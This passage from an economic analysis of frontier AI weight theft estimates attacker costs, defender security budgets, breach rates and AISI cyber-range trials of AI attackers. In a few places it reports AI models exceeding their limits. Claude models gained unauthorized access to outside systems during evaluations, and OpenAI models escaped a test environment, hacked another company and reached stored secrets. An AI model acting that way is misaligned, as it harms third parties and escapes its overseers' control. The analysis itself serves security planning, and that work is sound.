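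Lower exploit prices reduce the cost of each operation, but shorter exploit lifetimes raise it. If AI cut the price of a $3 million exploit chain to $600,000 but reduced its expected uses from 15 to three, the cost per operation would still be $200,000. If the chain targeted a device that owners rarely update and still lasted for 15 operations, the cost per operation would fall to $40,000. A thief who needs the chain only once would save $2.4 million in either case, provided they finished the theft before the fix arrived. Cheaper exploits may therefore help someone planning a single theft of weights more than an intelligence agency that reuses its tools for years.

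### How much of G a price can supply

For an outsider who needs a zero-day and has no stockpile, the price buyers actually pay is the minimum for one component of G. At 30% of Crowdfense's offers, the four exploits in the earlier budget would cost $360,000. This minimum doesn't apply to an attacker who can use an insider, a stolen password or a known flaw that the developer hasn't fixed. In Verizon's 2025 data, which Pesoli and colleagues cite, only 20% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a flaw.

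Exploit prices, like budgets, can't identify θ because they don't measure how often operations succeed. Exploit prices may also make little difference to an estimate of θ. If an attacker spends $10 million on staff and $200,000 on exploits, and m is 1, leaving the exploits out of G would change the estimate by 2%.

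## What AI developers spend on protecting weights

The defender's spending, H, is even harder to find than the attacker's, because exploits at least have advertised prices, while no leading AI developer publishes its security budget. An analyst has to estimate H from staffing, revenue and the level of protection a developer claims to have.

### What counts as defense spending

A security team protects customer records, payroll and office networks as well as weights. An expense should count as protecting the weights if cutting it would make their theft more likely. Laptop security counts because a thief may start with an employee's laptop, yet it would be missed if we counted only the staff and equipment assigned to the weights. Fraud checks on customer payments can mostly be left out.

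Some spending serves several purposes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during security evaluations. Tighter limits on the systems a model can reach during testing would protect outsiders and might also close a route for copying weights out.

H should not be divided by the number of attackers. If 20 groups try to steal a model in one year, each faces nearly the whole defense, because locks and encryption work against all of them at once. Staff time spent investigating intrusions is an exception.

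Protection also accumulates. Suppose a developer spends $300 million this year, and its existing protection loses 30% of its value annually as systems change and attackers learn. If the developer has spent the same amount every year for a long time, its accumulated protection is worth $1 billion. If its spending has doubled every year, its accumulated protection is worth about $460 million. Fast-growing AI companies are closer to the second case, so they have less accumulated protection than a bank with the same annual budget.

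H can be either accumulated protection or annual spending, as long as G is measured the same way. Accumulated protection can be compared with the cost of building an attack program from scratch, and annual spending with the average cost of a state's operations. Annual spending is easier to estimate. If an OC5 operation lasts three years, H should cover three years too.

Security also slows research, for example when staff need approval to use a model or can't move data freely. In a race model where the owner divides its resources between research and guarding, this lost research counts as resources used for guarding and belongs in H. RAND suggests limiting the loss by having staff use interfaces that resist copying, since most work with a model does not require unrestricted access to its full weights.

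### RAND's five security levels

RAND's levels help to link a budget to the attackers it is supposed to stop.

| Level | What it adds | Attacker it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Widely available protections, such as a second proof of identity at login and automatic updates | OC1: amateurs |
| SL2 | Thorough standard practice for a technology company, including encrypted weights and outside security tests | OC2: professionals making opportunistic attempts |
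| SL3 | Fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access, copy-resistant interfaces and a program against insider theft | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Stronger isolation, hardware that protects weights while they are in use, and closer checks on suppliers | OC4: standard operations by leading state institutions |
| SL5 | Completely isolated networks, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and specialized hardware | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states |

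Even SL5, RAND's top security level, doesn't guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a detailed set of requirements based on that level, defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" such operations. RAND based its benchmarks mainly on expert interviews, so reaching a level doesn't establish how often the matching attacker would succeed.

Up to SL3, a developer mainly has to pay for staff and software and put up with inconvenience. SL5 also requires new buildings and equipment, which the developer may have to order years in advance.

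### Where developers say they stand

Anthropic uses its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL), whose numbers don't correspond exactly to RAND's. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company adopted ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of that month listed the attackers ASL-3 was supposed to stop, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programs that specifically target Anthropic, sophisticated insiders and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. In RAND's terms, the attackers it covers are OC1, OC2 and much of OC3, but not the top two tiers, OC4 and OC5.

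Anthropic (2026), in the October version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, still describes ASL-3 as its current protection. It says it cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers, and it plans to harden its systems broadly by July 2027. It recommends stronger protection for the industry. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the policy names RAND's SL4 and calls for protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

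Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommended levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework described the kinds of security controls it would use without adopting RAND's levels. Both set requirements for models with particular abilities, so neither shows how secure the company's weights are today. An undated forum summary, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, puts most developers at SL2 or SL3. That estimate fits the scope of ASL-3, but it is an outsider's judgment.

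### The missing price of SL4 and SL5

No public cost estimate for SL4 or SL5 seems to exist. The best-known effort to make SL5 possible is the SL5 Task Force. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of its leaders, said it aims to let US developers deploy SL5 within three years. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, lists more than 50 participants, including data center operators and chip providers. The SL5 standard contains 43 controls and has a target date of 2028 or 2029. Its first version focuses on facilities, hardware and workforce because these take longest to prepare.

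Other sources discuss the cost without giving figures. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare four approaches and expect mandatory standards that protect against states to impose the highest costs. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program. Anthropic's announcement of its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* cites RAND's view that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community. If so, a developer could not reach SL5 today however much of its own money it spent.

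Anthropic probably has the best private estimate of what protecting weights costs. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a project to prototype its main workflows under extreme security, with a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines due by September 30, 2026. In May the company was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models for users in isolated environments soon. It has not published a figure for the lost productivity.

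EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) links to a report that Anthropic's prospectus shows $900.9 billion in committed infrastructure spending. If SL5 added 1% to that spending, it would cost about $9 billion, or $900 million a year over ten years. If it added 5%, it would cost about $4.5 billion a year. Both percentages are guesses, and a developer could reduce the cost by keeping its most valuable models in a few specially protected buildings.

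### Estimating the budget from staff and revenue

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected ASL-3, today's level of protection, to require roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. For a developer with 5,000 employees, that means 250 to 500 people. At $500,000 to $1 million each, including stock and overheads, they would cost $125 million to $500 million a year. The total number of employees and the cost per person are assumptions, and the estimate leaves out equipment and outside services.

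A second estimate is based on what large banks spend on cybersecurity. In a 2019 letter to shareholders, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, put the bank's spending at nearly $600 million a year, or about 0.55% of revenue. In 2021, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, put his bank's spending at more than $1 billion, or about 1.1% of revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $67 billion at an annual rate. At the banks' percentages, Anthropic would spend $370 million to $750 million a year on security.

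The two estimates overlap between $370 million and $500 million, but this doesn't strongly confirm either one. The revenue method may give too high a figure, because Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in a single quarter and a security team can hardly grow that fast. It may also give too low a figure. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent transfer, but a developer can't retrieve copied weights, so a developer may have reason to spend a larger share of its revenue on security.

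Cloud companies are less useful for comparison because their cybersecurity pledges include work on products and services that protect other organizations. In 2021 Google pledged $10 billion over five years, or $2 billion a year, and Microsoft pledged $20 billion over the same period, or $4 billion a year.

A developer can get some protection from its cloud provider without paying for it separately. In Yu's version of the contest function, that protection belongs in the constant b₂, not in H. The division between b₂ and H changes when a developer builds its own facilities. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centers because its own construction was expanding. Its H may therefore rise partly because it is taking over work that cloud providers used to do.

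Money does not seem to limit security at Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that the company had $131 billion on hand in October, and Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that its stock market debut raised another $81 billion. Specialists, time and researchers' patience with restrictions are probably scarcer, and a cash budget measures them poorly.

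### Anthropic's training delay

Protecting weights can cause substantial delays that don't appear in a developer's budget. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay in January.

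This is probably the delay Anthropic had already disclosed to investors. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported on October 26 that the company's filing mentioned a delay of more than a month. EconoTimes's account of the prospectus attributes the delay to stronger safeguards against weight theft and doesn't mention alignment.

The cost that belongs in H is

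cost = share of the delay due to security × days by which later models slip × value of a day

None of the three quantities is public. Amodei does not say how much of the delay is for security and how much is for alignment. The slip could be shorter than six weeks, because other research can continue and may make the eventual training run more productive.

The value of a day depends on competition. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delayed company could lose many customers if its competitors are close, but might lose very few if it has a long lead.

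Revenue gives a rough range for the cost of the delay. If Anthropic's revenue keeps growing 45% a quarter and the delay pushes that growth back six weeks, revenue would be about 16% lower, a loss of $2.6 billion a quarter at third-quarter levels. If other research makes up most of the lost time and growth is pushed back only one week, the loss would be about $470 million a quarter. At the 11% adjusted operating margin that Mowshowitz reports, the lost profit would be between $52 million and $290 million a quarter. It could be higher because much of the computing capacity is already committed, so each dollar of lost sales would reduce costs by less than 89 cents. It could also be lower because the computers reserved for training can serve customers in the meantime.

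Staff time matters less. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment. If each employee costs $1 million a year, six weeks of 100 people's time costs about $12 million, and the part spent on alignment does not belong in H.

Estimating the cost of the delay accurately would require Anthropic's internal revenue forecasts with and without it, the share of the delay needed for security alone, and the number of later models that the new protections will cover. If the protections cover several generations of models, their one-time cost should be spread over all of them.

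The decision also gives some indication of how much Anthropic has at stake. If the security share of the delay cost $300 million and lowered the chance of theft by one percentage point, it was worthwhile only if a theft would cost at least $30 billion. If it lowered the chance by ten points, $3 billion would be enough.

### Diminishing returns and the 37% rule

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, developed the standard model of how much a firm should spend on protection. Information has a vulnerability v, the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm makes no further investment. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability of an attack. Investing z lowers the probability of success to S(z, v), the breach function, and the firm chooses z to maximize

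[v − S(z, v)]L − z

The function S falls as z rises, but each dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The firm should stop when the last dollar lowers its expected loss by exactly one dollar. One of the two families of breach functions that Gordon and Loeb studied is

S(z, v) = v/(αz + 1)^β

where α and β measure how productive the investment is. For both families they proved that the best investment never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of vL, the expected loss without it.

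The ratio form of the contest function with m = 1 belongs to this family if the attacker's effort is fixed. If the owner starts with no protection, then v and β are both 1 and α is 1/(θG). For example, suppose θG is $10 million and a theft would cost the owner $10 billion.

| Defense spending | Chance of theft | Expected loss avoided by the last $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 9.1% | $9.1 billion |
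| $200 million | 4.8% | $430 million |
| $300 million | 3.2% | $150 million |
| $400 million | 2.4% | $80 million |

The best investment is about $306 million, or 3% of the potential loss. With β = 1, the ratio form limits the best investment to 25% of the expected loss, which is stricter than the general rule.

The 37% limit depends on the shape of the breach function. *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) gives an example in which the best investment approaches 50%, and shows that slightly weaker assumptions allow values close to 100%. *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule* (Baryshnikov, 2012) proves that the limit holds whenever the logarithm of the breach function is convex, which roughly means that each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by a smaller percentage than the one before.

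Weight security may violate this condition. An isolated network protects very little until the developer has closed its last outside connection, so the last dollars spent can add more protection than the first. A decisiveness exponent above 1 has a similar effect. If m = 2, θ = 1 and the attacker spends 39% of L, the developer does best by spending 48% of L.

The limit can also fail because attackers adapt. Gordon and Loeb hold the probability of an attack fixed, but a thief may give up when the defense is strong enough, which makes spending on defense more valuable. In the earlier deterrence example, where m is 1 and the owner commits its budget first, the owner's best choice is to spend more than 37% of the weights' value whenever θ is between about 0.37 and 0.68.

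Spending on security can also lose value when attackers adapt. A thief facing a stronger network may bribe an employee instead, or attackers may gradually learn to get around a defense, as in Bono's model. A developer that ignores this adaptation would overestimate how much a stronger network reduces risk and spend too much on it.

Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses from their model, but theft of a dangerous AI model could harm many people besides its owner. A company that considers only its own losses will spend less than would be best for society. The 37% rule is therefore a poor guide to what developers should spend, and it doesn't help much in estimating what they do spend. Under the rule, a theft that cost $10 billion would justify a budget of up to $3.7 billion, several times more than any estimate from staff or revenue.

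### A range for H

The staffing and revenue methods give a total security budget of $125 million to $750 million a year for a developer of Anthropic's size. Probably at least 40% of this, and possibly close to 100%, makes the weights harder to steal, because so much general security protects the routes to them. Annual spending on protecting weights is therefore between $50 million and $750 million, with a geometric midpoint of about $200 million.

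Lost research speed could easily cost more than that. At an 11% margin, Anthropic's costs are about $60 billion a year. If half goes to research, each 1% loss in research productivity costs $300 million a year.

| What H includes | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cash spending that protects weights at today's level | $50 million | $200 million | $750 million |
| The same, plus research losses of 0%, 1% or 2% | $50 million | $500 million | $1.35 billion |
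| Annual cash spending at SL5, if it adds 1%, 2% or 5% to infrastructure costs | $1 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion |

The first row is the best supported, since it uses a developer's staffing figure and budgets that banks have disclosed. The figures for research losses are placeholders until a developer publishes the results of a test like Anthropic's. The SL5 row is speculative and describes a level of protection that no developer claims to have.

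The range in the first row is wide mainly because the share of general security spending that protects weights is unknown and headcount and pay are uncertain. A developer could narrow the range considerably by publishing its total security spending and the number of people who work on protecting weights. Using the top of the range instead of the bottom raises the estimate of θ 15-fold if m is 1, and about fourfold if m is 0.5.

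As with attack costs, the budget and the success rate must describe the same case. Pairing a success rate measured at today's level of protection with the $2 billion cost of SL5, instead of about $200 million, would make θ ten times too large when m is 1.

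## How often attacks succeed, and what the record of AI companies shows

An analyst who has figures for G and H still needs q, the chance that an attack succeeds. Governments, insurers and security companies publish many numbers that look like estimates of q, but most measure something else.

A success rate per attempt is the share of attempts that reach their goal. A breach rate per organization-year is the share of organizations that have at least one breach in a year, however many attempts they faced. Neither rate measures the chance that a thief gets an organization's best-protected asset. For example, a developer that loses a list of customers' email addresses has had a breach, but the thief may not have come close to getting the weights.

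### From one attempt to a whole year

As with several paths into a network, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts in a year succeeds is

Q = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

An attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Converting an annual risk into a chance per attempt requires the number of attempts, which breach surveys rarely report. An annual risk of 10% implies a 10% chance per attempt if there was one attempt that year, 0.5% if there were 20, and 0.01% if there were 1,000.

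Confusing the two rates can badly distort θ. In the 20-attempt example, the odds of success are 0.053 per attempt and 1.79 per year. If m is 1, combining the annual odds with the cost of a single attempt would overstate θ 34-fold. Using the cost of all 20 attempts would reduce the discrepancy to a factor of 1.7.

Attempts on the same developer are also unlikely to be independent, because they face the same defenses. Suppose a developer has a serious weakness in one year out of four, and each attempt has a 20% chance of success in that year and no chance in the others. The average is still 5% per attempt, but the annual chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is only about 25%, because every attempt fails in three years out of four. If all the attempts in a year succeeded or failed together, the annual risk would be 5%.

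Someone who observed the 25% annual risk and assumed that attempts were independent would estimate the chance of success per attempt at 1.4%, less than a third of the true average. Attackers may also learn from their failures, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed.

### What breach surveys count

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, mainly from November 2024 to October 2025. It counts an incident as a breach only if someone unauthorized obtained data. The sample includes only organizations that were victims, so it can't show how many organizations avoided a breach or how many attempts failed. In an appendix, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue warns against treating the report's percentages as probabilities. For example, ransomware was present in 48% of the breaches, but this doesn't mean that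 an organization has a 48% chance of a ransomware attack.

Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses a database of more than 150,000 publicly known incidents to estimate that a typical firm has a 9.3% chance of at least one significant incident in the next year, up from 2.5% in 2008. The figure for information companies is 8.4%. Risk varies more with a firm's size than with its industry. Firms with revenue of $10 billion to $100 billion, a range that includes Anthropic, have 2.49 times the overall median risk. Multiplying the 9.3% figure by 2.49 would give about 23% a year.

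This is only a rough guide. An appendix to the study puts information companies at 1.55 times the median risk, which is hard to reconcile with a main chart that puts them below the typical firm. Cyentia counts only organizations in its incident database, which raises the estimate by leaving out firms with no known incident. It also misses incidents that never became public, which lowers the estimate. An incident need not involve theft, since the definition includes system failures and attacks that only block a website.

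The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses, rather than known victims, between August and December 2025. In the previous 12 months, 43% had noticed a breach or attack, as had 69% of businesses with at least 250 employees. Those figures include unsuccessful attacks, and about half of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing (deceptive messages). Counting only businesses that were victims of a cyber crime other than phishing lowers the annual rate from 43% to 3%.

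These figures mostly describe attacks by criminals, who can choose among thousands of victims and move on when one is difficult. A state that wants a particular developer's weights has far fewer alternative targets, so it may keep trying after a criminal would have given up. Verizon found state-affiliated attackers in close to 15% of breaches, but acknowledged that classified breaches are less likely to enter its data.

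The 15% and Cyentia's 8.4% are based on different definitions of an incident, so their product, 1.3%, is not a reliable estimate of an information company's annual risk from states. Applying it to a frontier developer would also assume that the developer is no more attractive to spies than an average software firm. Even then, it would be the risk of any state breach, not of weight theft. If one state breach in ten reached the weights, and half of those ended with a complete copy, the risk of theft would be one-twentieth of the risk of a breach, but neither fraction is known.

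The surveys also predate the AI models that became available to attackers in 2026. Cyentia's data end in 2024, and the other two sources stop in 2025. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) already described growing evidence that state-associated groups were using AI in cyber operations.

### What government red teams find

Red teams attack an organization with its permission. Their tests, unlike the surveys, cover a known number of operations against known targets. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs such tests on government agencies and on companies that operate critical infrastructure.

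An eight-month test against a federal civilian agency in 2023 simulated a long-term attack by a state, according to Security Boulevard's *Response to CISA Advisory (AA24-193A)* (2024). The testers gained full control of the agency's main network. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a later test in which testers with no prior knowledge of a critical infrastructure organization's technology also took control of its network.

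In August 2026 CISA published the results of simultaneous tests on two more critical infrastructure organizations. Its red team eventually gained full control of both networks. But eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* explains that the stronger organization stopped the first intrusion within minutes, and the test continued only because CISA then assumed that an attacker had already got in. The weaker organization received alerts but largely let the attack continue. It learned of the breach from CISA afterward, according to *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026).

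If the assumed access counts as a failure, the team succeeded from outside against three of these four organizations. With only four tests, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 19% to 99%. The estimate is even less certain because CISA publishes advisories to teach lessons and may be less likely to write about a test that the defenders won.

The 2026 tests come close to providing the data needed to estimate m, because the same attacker faced a weak defense and a strong one at the same time. But there were only two tests, and without the organizations' security budgets, they show only that the quality of the defense made a difference.

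The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, assesses military networks and weapons. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* covers 49 assessments in fiscal year 2022 and says shortages of staff and resources limited tests that imitated state attackers. A year later DOT&E reported more realistic exercises but still wanted more red-team resources. It also found that fairly simple attacks using radio signals had caused critical disruptions. Disrupting a mission is very different from copying a large file unnoticed, so those findings have little bearing on weight theft.

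RAND's tiers offer a rough way to compare these sources, although none of them classifies attackers that way.

| Source | What it measures | Attackers it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Characteristics of confirmed breaches | OC2 and OC3, with some OC4 |
| Cyentia Institute | Annual chance of a publicly known incident | OC1 to OC3 |
| DSIT and Home Office | Annual share of businesses that noticed a breach or attack | OC1 and OC2 |
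| CISA | Outcomes of long test intrusions | OC3, approaching OC4 |
| DOT&E | Performance of military networks under test | OC3, with some imitation of OC4 |

No source in the table reflects OC5. Even CISA's eight-month test was shorter than the year RAND allows for an OC4 operation, and a red team can't bribe employees or threaten their families. CISA's targets also weren't AI developers, which may protect their weights better than the rest of their networks. A 75% success rate for gaining control of a network could therefore be too low for a top-priority state operation, or much too high for theft of the weights.

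### Leaks and intrusions at AI companies

Two well-known developers have lost control of model weights, and neither case involved a break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of one of the company's older models and said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it.

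The people who leaked these weights already had them, so they spent almost nothing on the attack. Such cases count toward the constant b₁, the chance of a leak that costs the thief nothing, and are of little use for estimating θ. They suggest that a developer's security depends partly on whom it trusts with copies. Security against breaches in general also depends partly on third parties, which played a part in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 data, up from 30% a year earlier.

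Some outsiders have broken into AI companies but are not known to have taken weights. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023 and stolen details about the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its employees and board but not the public, partly because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

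From late November 2023, hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service read the email of Microsoft's senior leaders and of its security and legal staff. Microsoft detected them in January 2024 and announced the breach a week later, saying it had no evidence that they had reached its AI systems. In March it added that they had since gained access to some source code and internal systems. Microsoft had pledged an average of $4 billion a year for cybersecurity, many times the estimated security budget of an AI developer, although it also has far more to protect. The breach is evidence that a capable state can break into a very well-funded company, but it provides no evidence about whether the same hackers could have copied the OpenAI models that Microsoft runs in its cloud.

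Nothing that became public in 2026 clearly changes this record. As of early December, no break-in at a leading developer appears to have ended in a publicly confirmed theft of its closed weights. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) adds that they reached hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Secrets such as passwords and access keys might help a thief get to weights, but taking them is not weight theft. Distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers, doesn't count as weight theft either, since it copies some of the abilities and none of the weights.

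### What zero confirmed thefts can prove

A record of no thefts puts an upper limit on how often thefts happen. If they occur at random at an average rate of λ per developer per year, the chance of seeing none in T lab-years is e^(−λT), where a lab-year is one developer holding valuable closed weights for one year. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

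λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

With 20 lab-years, the bound is 0.15 thefts per developer per year. If only a fraction d of thefts become public, the bound rises to 3/(dT), where T is the number of lab-years. If d is 30%, the bound is 0.5 a year.

Twenty lab-years is a generous count. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have been the leading developers of closed models since about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Three companies over four years gives 12 lab-years. Including xAI, which introduced its first model in November 2023, would add three. Microsoft and Amazon run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in their clouds, and counting them as separate targets would add about seven more, for a total of 22. Meta released the weights of its main models openly for most of this period, so a thief would have gained little by stealing them.

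One could also argue for a much smaller number, because AI has changed what attackers can do so quickly that the years before 2026 may be poor evidence about today's risk. If only 2026 counts, the three leading developers provide about three lab-years.

| Lab-years without a confirmed theft | Upper bound if all thefts become public | If 30% do | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (three developers, 2026 only) | 1.0 a year | 3.3 | 10 |
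| 12 (three developers, four years) | 0.25 a year | 0.83 | 2.5 |
| 22 (with xAI and two cloud companies) | 0.14 a year | 0.45 | 1.4 |

The 12 lab-year row is the most defensible. At a 30% disclosure rate, its upper bound is 0.83 thefts per developer per year, so a given developer has up to a 56% chance of losing its weights at least once in a year. The public record is therefore compatible with anything from no thefts to a theft from each leading developer every year or two.

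These are upper bounds, not best estimates. If an analyst started by treating every possible rate as equally likely and then observed 12 lab-years without a disclosed theft, their average estimate would be 0.08 thefts per lab per year with full disclosure and 0.28 with 30% disclosure. The upper bounds would match those in the table.

The result also depends on what counts as a theft. Including Mistral, which kept some of its models closed from late 2023, would add about three lab-years but might also mean counting the Miqu leak. One loss in 15 lab-years gives an average of 0.07 per lab-year and an upper bound of 0.32, even assuming every loss was disclosed. A model of espionage between rivals can reasonably leave out the leak, because no rival had to overcome any defenses, but a model of the spread of dangerous weights should include it.

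The disclosure rate is the least reliable number in the calculation. The Meta and Mistral leaks became known because someone published the weights, which a state would have no reason to do. Microsoft disclosed its breach within a week of finding it, while the OpenAI intrusion took more than a year to become public. Because all of these cases became public, they can't show what share of thefts stays secret. The share that becomes public may be growing. Since December 2023, US rules have required publicly traded companies to disclose breaches that would matter to investors. Anthropic's listing brings it under those rules, but companies can only disclose thefts they have detected.

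If every theft took a year to become public, the latest year would provide no evidence, and the 12 lab-years would shrink to nine. The bound with full disclosure would then rise from 0.25 to 0.33.

### No theft or no serious attempt

The number of thefts per year depends on how often attackers try and how often those attempts succeed, while θ depends only on how often they succeed. A developer that no state has seriously attacked would have a clean record even if its defenses were poor.

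There is reason to suspect that serious attempts have been rare, or that some thefts remain secret. Today's protection at leading developers is probably not enough to stop an OC4 operation, and RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 of these a year. If so, strong defense probably doesn't explain why no thefts have been confirmed. States may have preferred cheaper ways to catch up, such as hiring a developer's staff or using openly released models, or they may have judged that a stolen model would be out of date within months.

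Attempts could become more common as models become more valuable, so a low rate of theft in the past is weak evidence of a low rate in the future. To estimate θ, it is more useful to assume a number of serious attempts and calculate how high q could be. If none of n independent attempts led to a publicly known theft, the 95% upper bound on q is (1 − 0.05^(1/n))/d. The last two columns of the table convert this bound to θ for OC4 operations that cost $10 million each against a $200 million defense, with m equal to 1.

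| Serious attempts in 12 lab-years | Highest q if all thefts become public | Highest q if 30% do | Highest θ if all do | Highest θ if 30% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | No limit | 69 | No limit |
| 12 | 22% | 74% | 5.7 | 56 |
| 120 | 2.5% | 8.2% | 0.5 | 1.8 |

The clean record would rule out a θ above 1 only if there had been 120 attempts and full disclosure. With one serious attempt per developer per year, the record is compatible with a contest that strongly favors the attacker, because the attacker in this example spends only a twentieth as much as the defender. A lower m would tighten the limits on θ. At m = 0.5, 12 attempts with full disclosure would limit θ to about 1.3.

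## Controlled trials of AI attackers

In tests on simulated networks, researchers know how many attempts were made and what they cost, which the record of AI companies doesn't show. They can also vary an AI model's budget while keeping the network's defenses the same. Breach data never allow this comparison, so these trials are the best available evidence on the decisiveness exponent m.

Most of the useful results come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It measures a model's effort in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Token counts convert to dollars at the model's price per token.

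### Two simulated company networks

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small company network. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the attack has 32 steps, involves about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each run has a limit of 100 million tokens. The table combines AISI's figures with results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

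| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Runs that completed all 32 | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | None | $85 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), first version | 22 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | – | 3 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | About 11 | None | $46 |
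| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Fewer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | $1.19 |

Results depended heavily on how many tokens the models could use. AISI found that no model could complete the range with fewer than 30 million tokens, and the first version of Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million. Twenty hours of expert work would cost about $3,500, based on the US hacking program GENIE's cost of about $350,000 per staff member per year. Opus 4.6 completed half the steps for $85, but a half-finished attack may be worth nothing to a thief.

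AISI then built harder ranges. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, has stronger security and no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, at a median of $429 and 42.6 hours per run, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, at a median of $168 and 15.4 hours. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% lower confidence bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is 78%.

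The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit their use for hacking, and nobody defended the network during the attacks. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Even so, no model had completed The Last Ones, which AISI describes as weakly defended, until April.

### Estimating m from a spending curve

Twelve successes out of 12 put no upper limit on the odds of success, so the success rate alone can't be used to estimate m. The cost of each success is more informative. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, plot the average score that a model has reached by each level of token spending. When a run counts simply as a success or a failure, this is the share of runs that have succeeded so far. If the ratio form of the contest function is right, and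 the defense doesn't change, that curve is

q(G) = G^m / (G₅₀^m + G^m)

where G₅₀ is the amount of attack spending at which half the runs have succeeded. If every run eventually succeeds, G₅₀ is just the median cost. For GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, it is $168.

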